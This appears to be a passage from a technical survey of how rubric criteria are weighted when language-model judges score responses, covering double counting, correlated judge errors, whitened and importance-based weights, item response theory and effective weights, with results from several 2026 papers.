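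Later work casts some doubt on how general the bias is. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argued that the average weights of a large group can't establish a bias in individuals. If people disagree about what matters, their average weights tend towards equality. With four criteria at about a quarter each, an objective that has two of them gets half the weight, regardless of how any one person weighted them. An experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that splitting a criterion could raise or lower its weight. The suggested cause is that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the criteria and only partly how strongly they feel about them. In the simple model in the table, splitting always raises the total weight, so insufficient adjustment is at best part of the explanation.

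In these experiments, people chose their own weights. Splitting a topic into several criteria can have a stronger effect when each label has a fixed weight, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because nobody adjusts the weights. If a language model writes three Essential criteria about accuracy where it might have written one, the points for accuracy triple. A topic's weight then depends partly on how many criteria the model happened to divide it into.

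### Reasons and the reasons behind them

Philosophers discuss a similar problem about weighing reasons. Suppose a friend is in pain. One reason to go to the pharmacy is that it sells painkillers, and another is that painkillers would relieve the pain. Both count in favour of going, but adding their weights would overstate the case, because selling painkillers matters only for the relief they would bring. If the pharmacy is also next to a post office and there is a letter to send, that adds weight.

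Shyam Nair, in *How Do Reasons Accrue?* (2016), examines how the combined strength of several reasons depends on the strength of each. Barry Maguire and Justin Snedegar, in *Normative Metaphysics for Accountants* (2021), treat cases like the pharmacy as a threat to the familiar picture of deliberation as weighing reasons on a pair of scales. They defend the picture by distinguishing derivative reasons from the reasons they derive from, so that the same weight isn't counted twice.

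The distinction explains why a means and its end shouldn't both get full weight. It also explains why the wording of a list isn't enough to detect double counting. Whether "is honest" and "avoids harm to the user" count the same thing twice depends on why the list's author values honesty. An author who thinks honesty matters only because deception harms people should give it no weight beyond the harm it prevents, but one who thinks a harmless lie is still wrong has two separate reasons and should count both. Another section discusses the same question for repeated principles in written constitutions.

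Derivative reasons can still be useful. A person may know that a pharmacy is open without knowing whether its painkillers will work. Likewise, a judge that can't tell whether a claim is true may be able to check whether a reliable source supports it. The source is then evidence of truth, and checking for it can replace the truth criterion that the judge can't apply. Adding points for both is double counting if the rubric treats the source as a separate part of the response's value.

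### Merging criteria and keeping only ends

The most direct way to fix duplicates is to merge them into one criterion with one weight. In the example, replacing "clarity" and "easy to follow" with a single criterion of weight 3 restores A's lead. When one criterion is a means to another, the remedy is to keep only the end. The Government Analysis Function describes a technique called laddering, which uses a series of "how" and "why" questions to find the fundamental objectives. If the only answer to "why do short sentences matter?" is another criterion on the list, the rubric doesn't need the criterion about short sentences.

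Both remedies can go too far. "Clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging" would make a poor single criterion, because a response that satisfies four of the five gets either full credit or none. Aich and colleagues treat such bundles as a separate fault. When they merged criteria in their 60 rubrics, the average relevance of the remaining criteria rose because each covered more of the task. They warn that optimising a rubric for average relevance will therefore lead to bundling.

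Merging also leaves fewer criteria, so in reinforcement learning all the responses in a group are more likely to get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from such a group. This is a good reason to keep a prerequisite such as "code compiles" for a model that can't yet pass the tests. A goal such as "the reader understands" is also often harder to judge than the means to it, so scores based only on goals may be noisier.

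*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) removes overlapping criteria and doesn't use a fixed sum. It predicts which of two computer programs people will prefer. A language model compares the programs on each criterion. If they tie, the model splits that criterion into at most two narrower ones and discards any that repeat or conflict with the rest. A final judge then reads the verdicts and chooses a program. Li and colleagues preferred this to fixed weights because a large difference in correctness may outweigh several small advantages in style. The full method was 66.3% accurate, compared with 60.4% for a single overall judgement, but it included several other changes, so the gain can't be attributed to removing overlap. The final judge also has no visible weights, so it is hard to tell whether a repeated point still influences it too much.

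### A fixed budget for each category

Setting a weight budget for each category limits double counting even if no one finds every duplicate. The designer groups the criteria into categories, gives each category a fixed share of the total weight, and divides that share among its criteria. If the clarity category has a budget of 3, adding "easy to follow" as a second criterion gives each a weight of 1.5, and the scores go back to 6.0 and 5.7.

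MBABench-2.0, a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, uses this design. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, describe its 129 criteria, which finance experts sorted into 12 categories. Formatting has 36 criteria and 9.5% of the weight. Accuracy has 3 criteria and 19%. If all 129 criteria had equal weights instead, formatting would have 28% and accuracy about 2%. The formula for one criterion is

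weight = (b·d ÷ total of b·d over the category's applicable criteria) × category budget

Here b is 12, 5, 2 or 1, depending on the criterion's importance. The discount d is 0.35 for nine criteria that an agent can largely meet by keeping what was already in the starting workbook, and 1 for the rest. When a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its weight goes to the others in its category. In the category for assumptions, which has a budget of 7%, a criterion about dates rises from 2.94% to 3.21% of the total when one of the other six doesn't apply.

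The budget keeps duplicate criteria in one category from taking weight from other categories, but they can still distort the weights within their own. Suppose the clarity category contains "clear" and "concise", each with a weight of 1.5. If someone adds "easy to follow", which duplicates "clear", each criterion gets 1. The total weight on clear writing rises from 1.5 to 2, and the weight on concision falls from 1.5 to 1.

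A budget also doesn't correct for overlap between categories. In MBABench-2.0, "Single date driver", in the assumptions category, requires one cell that controls every date in the model, so that an analyst can easily move the whole timeline. "Time-period flexibility", in the flexibility category, concerns whether a model can run with a later start date or a longer duration. A single controlling date is largely a means to that flexibility, so a workbook with fixed dates may lose credit in both categories. The benchmark's pass rate is even less protected against overlap, because it doesn't use the budgets. To pass, a workbook must get its final answers right and violate only a few criteria at each level of importance, and one fault that breaks two overlapping criteria counts as two violations.

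To set the budgets, the Government Analysis Function recommends weighting the criteria within each group and then comparing the groups through their most important swings. A criterion's final weight is its own weight multiplied by the weights above it. This is more careful than dividing points by intuition, but the splitting bias can reappear when the groups themselves are weighted. In MBABench-2.0, formatting, structure and documentation are separate categories with a combined weight of 27.5%. The experts might have chosen a different figure for a single category called "presentation".

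### Agreement as a sign of importance

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Voices, One Reward* that repetition can be informative, whereas all the remedies above treat it as an error. They asked a language model to write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and give each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. They then combined the lists and deleted only word-for-word duplicates. They reason that if similar criteria appear independently under several roles, those criteria are probably important, and merging them would reduce their influence.

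One of their examples makes this plausible. A user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, which no single response could reasonably provide. The nine criteria from the combined roles have a total weight of 25. One gives 3 points for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical and setting limits, and another gives 3 points for acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. These are nearly the same criterion, so about a quarter of the weight goes to a single acknowledgment, but that is arguably the most important thing a response can say. The rubric from a single general evaluator instead gave 3 points for listing all the companies.

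There is also a mathematical case for the practice. Suppose three of the five roles give a criterion a weight of 3 and the other two omit it. The weights add up to 9, and dividing by five gives 1.8, the average weight if an omission counts as 0. Dividing every total by five doesn't change which response scores highest, so adding up the repeated criteria is equivalent to averaging five opinions about what matters, which people wouldn't normally call double counting.

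The argument depends on why a role leaves out a criterion. A linguist who leaves out factual accuracy may think it essential but regard it as the expert's job. The educator and the linguist were both told to consider how well a response communicates, so some of their agreement about clarity came from the choice of roles. One language model also played all five roles under different instructions, so the roles may share its mistakes. A later section covers weights that correct for this kind of correlation. The deletion rule also fits the argument poorly, because a criterion that two roles share counts twice if they word it differently but only once if they word it identically.

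Fu and colleagues tested having a language model consolidate the combined list before the judge uses it. The figures show how often the resulting scores picked the right response on two benchmarks for judges.

| Model | RewardBench-2, combined list | RewardBench-2, consolidated | JudgeBench, combined list | JudgeBench, consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.2% | 46.2% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
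| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 52.7% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 57.1% |

Consolidation clearly hurt, but the same step removed conflicting criteria. The loss may come from those deletions, from careless merging, or from the lower weight on points of agreement.

Another comparison suggests that repetition explains only part of the benefit. With the smallest model, a rubric from one general evaluator scored 40.3% on RewardBench-2 and 40.9% on JudgeBench. Running that evaluator five times and combining the lists raised the scores to 43.9% and 45.1%, about a third of the gain from using five different roles. The roles also covered points that the general evaluator missed, which could explain the rest of the gain even if agreement among the roles added nothing.

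A cleaner test would merge the overlapping criteria into one and compare two weights for it: the sum of the original weights and their average. If the sum did better, the extra weight from the overlap would be justified. The rubric could then assign that weight explicitly to the merged criterion, and the judge would need to check the feature only once.

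## Correlated verdicts that repeat the same evidence

When verdicts serve as evidence of which answer is better, their weights should account for errors they share. Suppose a judge compares two answers to a medical question on three criteria: "is well reasoned", "shows expertise" and "gives the right dose". Reasoning and expertise are different, so merging them would be a mistake, but a confident tone may make the judge overrate both.

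### The best weights for correlated evidence

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, give the problem a mathematical form. Let Y be +1 if response A is really better and −1 if response B is. The verdict on criterion i is a number that is positive when it favours A:

verdict i = μi·Y + noise i

The edge μi is how much the verdict favours the better response on average. The noise is everything else that moves the verdict, including the judge's mistakes. The diagonal of the matrix Σ holds the variance of each criterion's noise, and the other entries hold the covariances between the noise of different criteria.

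A weighted sum of the verdicts leans towards the better response by w·μ, the sum of each weight times its edge. Its noise has variance wᵀΣw, the sum of wi·wj·Σij over every i and j. Good weights make the lean large relative to the noise, so the quantity to maximise is

ratio = (w·μ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw)

Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of picking the worse response is at most exp(−ratio/2), provided that very large errors are rare enough.

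To find the best weights, consider a small increase in one weight wi. It raises w·μ in proportion to μi, and it raises the noise variance in proportion to the i-th entry of Σw. At the best weights, no such change can improve the ratio, so the entries of Σw must be proportional to the edges. Solving for w gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

This is a maximum by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w·μ)² ≤ (wᵀΣw)(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). Statisticians call the same formula Fisher's linear discriminant.

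In the medical example, let all three criteria have an edge of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The noise on reasoning and the noise on expertise have a correlation of 0.8, and the noise on the dose is independent of both. If reasoning and expertise each have weight p and the dose has weight q, the entries of Σw are 1.8p, 1.8p and q. These entries must be equal because the edges are equal, so p is q/1.8, or about 0.56q. Together, reasoning and expertise should therefore count about 1.11 times as much as the dose, but uniform weights make them count twice as much.

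### When the edges are unknown

Calculating Σ⁻¹μ requires the edges, and estimating those takes examples in which someone already knows the better response. Shen and colleagues avoid this with whitened weights, which need only Σ:

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2)·(1, 1, ..., 1)

Whitening converts the verdicts into uncorrelated quantities with equal variance, weights them equally, and translates the result back into weights on the original criteria. In the example, it divides the weights on reasoning and expertise by the square root of 1.8 instead of by 1.8, so it only partly corrects for the double counting.

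| Weights | Reasoning and expertise together, relative to dose | Ratio | Wrong choices, if noise is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 to 1 | 1.96 | 8.1% |
| Expertise deleted, the others equal | 1 to 1 | 2.00 | 7.9% |
| Whitened | 1.49 to 1 | 2.07 | 7.5% |
| Optimal | 1.11 to 1 | 2.11 | 7.3% |

With uniform weights, the judge would do slightly better without the expertise criterion, even though that criterion's verdicts are as informative as any other's. This happens whenever the correlation is above 0.75. But the error rates differ by less than a percentage point, which fits the earlier finding that crude weights often do well. The difference is much larger when more criteria share an error. If ten criteria had noise correlated at 0.8 and the dose criterion were an eleventh, the judge would pick the wrong answer 11.4% of the time with uniform weights and 6.8% with optimal weights.

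Whitened weights are optimal only when the edges follow one particular pattern. In the example, reasoning and expertise would each need an edge 1.34 times that of the dose. Shen and colleagues justify whitened weights as the safest choice when nothing is known about which whitened quantities carry the signal. For someone who thinks all the original criteria are equally informative, Σ⁻¹ is the better choice.

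The optimal weights can be negative. If the edge on expertise is only 0.5, the best weights are 1.67 for reasoning, −0.83 for expertise and 1 for the dose. A high verdict on expertise is then mostly a sign of the shared error, so subtracting it cancels part of the error in the verdict on reasoning. This is sensible for choosing between two finished answers, but as a training reward it would penalise a model for showing expertise. The framework that Shen and colleagues use requires weights of zero or more.

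No choice of weights helps if every pair of criteria has the same noise correlation ρ and all the edges and variances are equal. Uniform weights are then already optimal, and m criteria provide only as much evidence as

m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. However many criteria someone adds, this number stays below 1/ρ.

### How strongly judges' ratings correlate

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in human raters in 1920. Judges' ratings on nominally separate criteria are often highly correlated, but this alone does not show a halo effect, because good responses tend to be good in several ways.

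*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis, which looks for a few factors that explain the correlations among ratings. It used 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. Correctness, completeness and style all had loadings of about 0.8 on one factor. Together with their loadings on the other two factors, this implies a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style. Conciseness and safety had loadings close to zero on that factor, so the judge did not give every criterion the same rating. The analysis doesn't show how much of the 0.81 comes from responses that really were both correct and well written.

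In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, giving each essay five sub-scores. The average correlation between a judge's sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. To separate out the effect of essay quality, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the skill, then correlated what the model left unexplained. These residual correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, depending on the judge, with a mean of 0.26.

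If the noise correlation is roughly 0.26, five sub-scores provide as much evidence as about 2.4 independent ones, and even a hundred would provide less than four independent ones. The figure is uncertain because residual correlations depend heavily on how the model is fitted. For the same human raters, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

It is also unclear whether language models show a stronger halo effect than trained people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but in it the models marked Portuguese essays and the people marked English ones. When both marked the same English essays, no model had a higher residual correlation than the more halo-prone of the two human raters, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

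Asking for each sub-score in a separate call reduced the median residual correlation across six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16. With that reduction, five sub-scores would carry as much evidence as about 3 independent ones, up from about 2.2. Separate calls help even when the correlations are all equal, in which case reweighting can't help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses one call per criterion in its main experiments, citing the halo effect. Separate calls cost more, and they don't remove errors that the model would make on each criterion anyway, such as scoring confident prose too highly.

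### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen and colleagues use whitened weights in a larger method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. Filters then remove criteria that overlap with others or that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

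The resulting rubrics were tested on 350 JudgeBench pairs and about 10,200 human preferences from the PPE collection. The figures show how often each judge picked the right response.

| Judge and test | No rubric | Refined rubric, uniform weights | Refined rubric, model-assigned weights | Refined rubric, whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
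| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9% | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, 14.4 of the 17.7 points gained came before the weighting step. Most of those 14.4 points came from letting the model see sample responses when it wrote the rubrics. These rubrics scored 66.8% without any refinement, while rubrics written from the prompt alone scored 42.9%, well below the score with no rubric. Weighting accounted for a larger share of the gain for Llama, with half on JudgeBench and about two thirds on PPE.

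Whitened weights score only 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than model-assigned ones. On JudgeBench with GPT-4o, the difference is about three pairs out of 350. The improvement on PPE is more convincing because PPE is a much larger test.

Another result fits the theory better. When the process stopped after 20 rejections instead of 15, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with uniform weights but barely changed with whitened weights, from 73.3% to 73.1%. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from correlated criteria. However, limits of 5 and 10 gave less regular results, and the limit of 15 that they used throughout was the best of the four on this test.

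There is a gap between the theory and the method. The theory needs the covariance of the noise, but without labelled examples, Shen and colleagues estimate Σ from the raw scores. Two criteria can agree because they share an error or because both are right, and raw scores mix the two. If either response is equally likely to be better, the covariance of the raw verdicts is

Σ + μμᵀ

Suppose two criteria have an edge of 1 and independent noise with variance 1, while a third is pure noise with variance 1. The best weights are 1, 1 and 0. Whitening the raw verdicts gives 0.58, 0.58 and 1, so the useless criterion gets the highest weight. The filters may remove such a criterion, but whitening also underweights, to a lesser degree, any criterion that agrees with others because it is accurate. The optimal formula avoids this problem because replacing Σ with Σ + μμᵀ only rescales its weights, but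 it needs the edges as inputs.

The matrix is also hard to estimate. Twenty criteria have 190 pairwise correlations, and eight sample responses are too few to estimate them because the resulting 20-by-20 matrix would have no inverse. Any practical version needs more responses or some way to stabilise the estimate.

### Why removing redundancy does not settle importance

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a failure that whitening can't fix. Two responses answer a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris, and the other names the wrong city but includes a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing are separate criteria with equal weights, the wrong answer wins 2 to 1. If the three verdicts are also uncorrelated and have equal variances, whitening leaves their weights equal, so the wrong answer still wins.

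Their alternative, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, asks a language model which criterion in each pair should carry more weight for the prompt. It asks in both orders and ignores a preference that changes with the order. Each accepted preference sets the ratio between the two weights to a fixed value α, and a tie sets it to 1. The weights come from the principal eigenvector of the matrix of these ratios. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the method has the model reconsider them. If α is 2 and the model ranks correctness above both the heading and the closing, which tie, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The right and wrong answers then tie, and any larger α makes the right answer win.

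Yang and colleagues compared several weighting methods on six benchmarks, using the same criteria and verdicts for every method, so any difference in accuracy comes from the weights.

| Benchmark | Uniform | Whitened | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
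| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

On average, whitening gained 1.7 points over uniform weights, and pairwise importance gained 2.6. Importance labels in the style of *Rubrics as Rewards* gained 1.5, almost as much as whitening, without using any correlations.

Two details of the comparison with whitening favour the importance method. Yang and colleagues chose α and the threshold for reconsidering comparisons separately for each benchmark, although every α they tested from 2 upwards still beat whitening on average across four benchmarks. They also prompted the model to treat a duplicate criterion as less important than a specific, unique requirement. The method therefore corrects for some redundancy too, so its results against whitening don't cleanly separate the effect of importance from that of overlap.

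Without that instruction, importance weights could leave double counting in place. Suppose one criterion is twice as important as each of three near-duplicates. Weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 represent those judgements correctly, but the three duplicates together outweigh the important criterion by 3 to 2. The formula Σ⁻¹μ accounts for both overlap and informativeness, since Σ describes what the verdicts share and μ describes how informative each one is. An obvious experiment would be to estimate μ from importance judgements and then apply Σ⁻¹. Importance would be an imperfect substitute for informativeness, because a criterion can be very important yet hard for a judge to check.

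The training results point the same way as the accuracy figures. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with each set of weights and evaluated them with five measures on three benchmarks. Whitened weights beat uniform ones in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and pairwise importance beat whitened weights in all 15. These are the scores on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities:

| Model trained | Before training | Uniform | Whitened | Pairwise importance |
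|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.2 | 61.5 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 |

Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on BiGGen Bench. The model scored 81.3 with uniform weights and 82.8 with whitened ones. This gain of 1.5 points is close to the 1.4 in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which is encouraging because the two teams used different rubrics and judges. The further gain from pairwise importance is less certain because Shen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to choose those weights and to grade the trained models, so its preferences may have influenced both steps.

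### Inferring quality instead of adding points

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum altogether. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here, each criterion j has a difficulty bj and a discrimination aj, which is how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. A response of quality z meets the criterion with probability

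P = Φ(aj·(z − bj))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A neural network predicts aj and bj from the text of the prompt and criterion, and verdicts collected during training update it. The method starts from a normal distribution over z, multiplies it by the probability of each observed verdict, and uses the most probable value of z as the reward.

Suppose an easy, a medium and a hard criterion have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, discriminations of 1 and equal points. With a standard normal starting distribution, three responses that each meet two criteria get different rewards.

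| Criteria met | Points | Inferred quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 2 | 0.34 |
| Easy and hard | 2 | 0.37 |
| Medium and hard | 2 | 0.25 |

A good response would rarely fail the easy criterion, so failing it lowers the estimate most. This makes sense if the criteria are evidence of one underlying quality. If they are separate, equally valuable parts of a good response, all three responses deserve the same reward. Yazdani and colleagues limit their method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared quality.

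The ranking also depends on the shape of the curve. If a logistic curve replaces Φ, responses are again ranked by a weighted sum, with the discriminations as weights.

Yazdani and colleagues also derive which weights would make a sum most sensitive to a small change in quality:

wj ∝ aj·φ(aj·(z − bj)) ÷ [P(1 − P)]

Here φ is the normal density. The numerator is the rate at which the chance of passing rises with quality, which acts as the edge when two responses are close in quality. The denominator is the variance of the verdict, so the formula is again Σ⁻¹μ, for verdicts with no shared noise. The best weights depend on z, so no fixed set is best for all responses. For a response of quality 1, the easy criterion should have a weight of 2.43 and the hard one 1.60, and for a response of quality −1 the weights swap.

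The method assumes that verdicts are independent once the quality of the response is known, so it would treat two paraphrases of a criterion as two separate pieces of evidence. When Yazdani and colleagues tested this assumption, the inferred quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. The share of pairs with leftover redundancy was 3.4 to 11.9 points higher than chance would produce among the criteria with the most similar wording, and within 0.7 points of chance among the least similar. They suggest modelling the remaining dependence as a next step.

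Across four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met an average of 75.1% of criteria after training with the new reward, compared with 73.4% after training with ordinary rubric points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Each condition had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the gain would vary from run to run.

Another reason for caution comes from a test in which the researchers hid one verdict and predicted it from the others. For ranking responses on a given criterion, their method did no better than a plain average of the other verdicts. It did better only when they ranked verdicts on different criteria together, where it helps to know which criteria are hard.

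They also added artificial errors to the verdicts and measured how well each reward preserved the advantages calculated from error-free verdicts. Their method did better than a plain count of criteria met when the errors affected only some of the criteria. The plain count did slightly better when the judge's excess leniency depended on response length, the kind of error that many verdicts share.

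## Why stated weights differ from actual influence

A criterion can have more or less influence than intended even when it doesn't overlap with any other. Suppose accuracy and clarity have equal weights, but across many responses the standard deviation is 0.05 for accuracy ratings and 0.20 for clarity ratings. Two responses will typically differ four times as much in clarity as in accuracy, so clarity usually determines which one scores higher.

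### Each criterion's share of the variance

The score S is the sum of the terms wi·xi, so its variance is the sum of the covariances of those terms with S. Dividing each covariance by the total gives the criterion's share:

share of criterion i = wi·cov(xi, S) ÷ var(S)

Expanding S splits the numerator into wi²·var(xi), which comes from the criterion itself, and a term wi·wj·cov(xi, xj) for every other criterion j. In 1968, the psychometricians Stanley and Wang called this share the effective weight. In the example, the effective weight depends on the covariance between accuracy and clarity.

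| Correlation between accuracy and clarity | Share of accuracy | Share of clarity |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 14% | 86% |
| 0 | 6% | 94% |
| −0.5 | −8% | 108% |

The negative share means that more accurate responses tend to get lower scores, because they tend to be less clear and clarity dominates the total. If accuracy has a weight of 5 and clarity 3, as in the earlier example, accuracy's share is still only 15% when the two are uncorrelated. For equal shares, accuracy would need four times the weight of clarity.

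If a fraction p of responses meet a yes-or-no criterion, its variance is p(1 − p). A criterion that 95% of responses meet therefore has about a fifth the variance of one that half meet.

A small share can be appropriate. If the responses hardly differ in accuracy, then accuracy should rarely determine which one scores higher, however important it is. The weights still act as exchange rates. Problems arise when the spread of the ratings reflects something other than real differences in value, such as an arbitrary scale or a judge's confidence.

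### Swing weighting and the range of a scale

Response A beat response B by 6.0 to 5.7. Suppose the rater decides that no response will ever score below 0.4 for clarity, and rescales the range from 0.4 to 1 to run from 0 to 1. A's clarity score falls from 0.5 to 0.17 and B's from 0.9 to 0.83. With the same weights of 5 and 3, B now wins by 5.5 to 5.0. Steele, Carmel and colleagues (2009) warn in *Uses and Misuses of Multicriteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) in Environmental Decision Making* that if the weights stay constant, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales.

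Swing weighting avoids the problem because its question changes with the range. The rater now has to ask how much a move from 0.4 to 1 in clarity is worth, compared with a move from 0 to 1 in accuracy. If value rises in proportion to the rating, the answer is

new weight = old weight × new range ÷ old range

which gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A then scores 4.8 and B 4.5, and A's lead is 0.3 again.

People find this adjustment difficult. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a buyer who cares mostly about price and is choosing between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest, a Cavalier, is no better than the others on fuel economy, performance or style, and the most expensive, an Accord, is the best in all three respects. If the buyer scores each criterion from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the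 best, a $200 difference in price spans the whole price scale.

| Weights | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adjusted for range | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partly adjusted | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Fully adjusted | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

(The scores follow from Monat's weights and ratings. Monat's text gives the Accord 0.3 in the first row, but the products add up to 3.0.)

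The middle row assumes that people make 62% of the required adjustment. In a 1995 experiment by Fischer, people using swing weighting made about that much of it, while people who rated importance made 12%. So in practice, people using swing weighting could still pick the Cavalier.

Monat proposes combining ordinary importance weights with global scales, whose ends come from the buyer's experience or aspirations instead of from the cars on the list. Monat objects to using swing weights on a global scale because this would correct for range twice. That seems wrong, since a swing weight for a fixed range corrects for that range only once. But fixed ends are a good idea with either kind of weight. The Government Analysis Function also recommends describing at least the upper and lower limits of each criterion, and warns that people may otherwise have different ranges in mind. For a graded rubric,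 that means describing a response that would be rated 0 and one that would be rated 1.

### Evidence from composite indicators

Composite indicators, such as university league tables, are weighted sums that cover many countries or institutions, so each criterion's influence is easy to measure. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) examined six of these indicators. It measures a criterion's influence as the fraction by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that criterion were held fixed. Unlike the covariance share, this fraction is never negative and allows for curved relationships, but the fractions for different criteria can add up to more than 1.

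In one example, a dean gives publications, teaching and administrative work equal weights. Even if all three have the same variance, a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration gives each of those two an influence of 0.66, while publications have 0.23. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching.

The 2009 Human Development Index shows a similar pattern in real data:

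| Indicator | Weight | Fall in variance if fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 81% |
| GDP per capita | 33% | 84% |

Enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence, because countries that do well on one indicator tend to do well on all of them. Negative correlations can reduce an indicator's influence. In the Sustainable Society Index, "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" both have a weight of 2/7, but holding the first constant would cut the index's variance by about two thirds, while holding the second constant would cut it by only 9%.

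Often, no set of positive weights can make each criterion's influence proportional to its stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would do this for five indices, and in four of them some of the weights were negative. For example, if a score has two criteria with a correlation of 0.74, the average in the 2009 index, a criterion with a weight of zero still accounts for 0.74², or 55%, of the variance in the score, so no positive weights can make the other criterion three times as influential.

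These results show that weights are poor guides to what drives a ranking, but they don't show that the exchange rates are wrong. A country that improves only its enrolment gains a third as much as one that makes an equal improvement on the scale for life expectancy, just as the weights imply. Which sense of influence matters depends on the use. GRPO learns from differences among the responses in a group, so covariance matters there. Averaged over the group, the product of a response's advantage and its rating on criterion i is

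cov(xi, S) ÷ standard deviation of S

Training therefore tends to reinforce whatever varies together with the total, including features with little or no weight of their own.

### Reward gain imbalance

Even yes-or-no criteria can differ in scale, because many systems score them by the judge's confidence instead of its verdict of met or unmet. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the log-probability that the judge answers "Yes" minus the log-probability that it answers "No". A judge may separate good from bad responses by 30 points on an obvious criterion and by 10 on a vague one.

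Fan and colleagues define the gain Δk of criterion k as the judge's average score for responses that really satisfy it, minus its average score for those that don't. Each score is then

score = ak + Δk·Yk + residual

where ak is the average score when the criterion is unmet, and Yk is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the score by the weight wk puts wk·Δk in front of Yk. Satisfying the criterion therefore adds wk·Δk to the reward on average, so this product is the effective weight.

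The differences can be large. When the small model Mistral-7B judged responses in PointRubric, a dataset that records which criteria each response meets, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of about 9.3. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the mean has about 2.5 times the effective weight of one whose gain is one standard deviation below.

Fan and colleagues found that correcting for unequal gains made the rankings less accurate. They subtracted ak from each score and divided by Δk, which makes every gain equal to 1, using the true labels to calculate the gains. They then counted how often the rewards put a whole group of responses in the right order, where a response that satisfies more criteria should rank higher. On PointRubric, the share of perfectly ranked groups fell from 75.30% to 70.26% (from 314 to 293 of 417 groups). It also fell with a larger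 judge, Qwen3.6-27B, and on a second dataset, RubricHub-6.

They explain that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. Suppose two criteria have gains of 20 and 4, and the residuals on both have a standard deviation of 3. If one response satisfies both criteria and another satisfies neither, the better response leads by 24 points on average in raw scores. The noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 6, so a wrong order is very unlikely. After equalising, which divides each score by its gain, the lead is 2 and the noise is 1.08. If the noise is normal, the order is then wrong about 3% of the time. The judge barely distinguishes good from bad on the second criterion, and equalising makes that criterion count as much as the reliable one. This fits the earlier result that more informative evidence deserves more weight.

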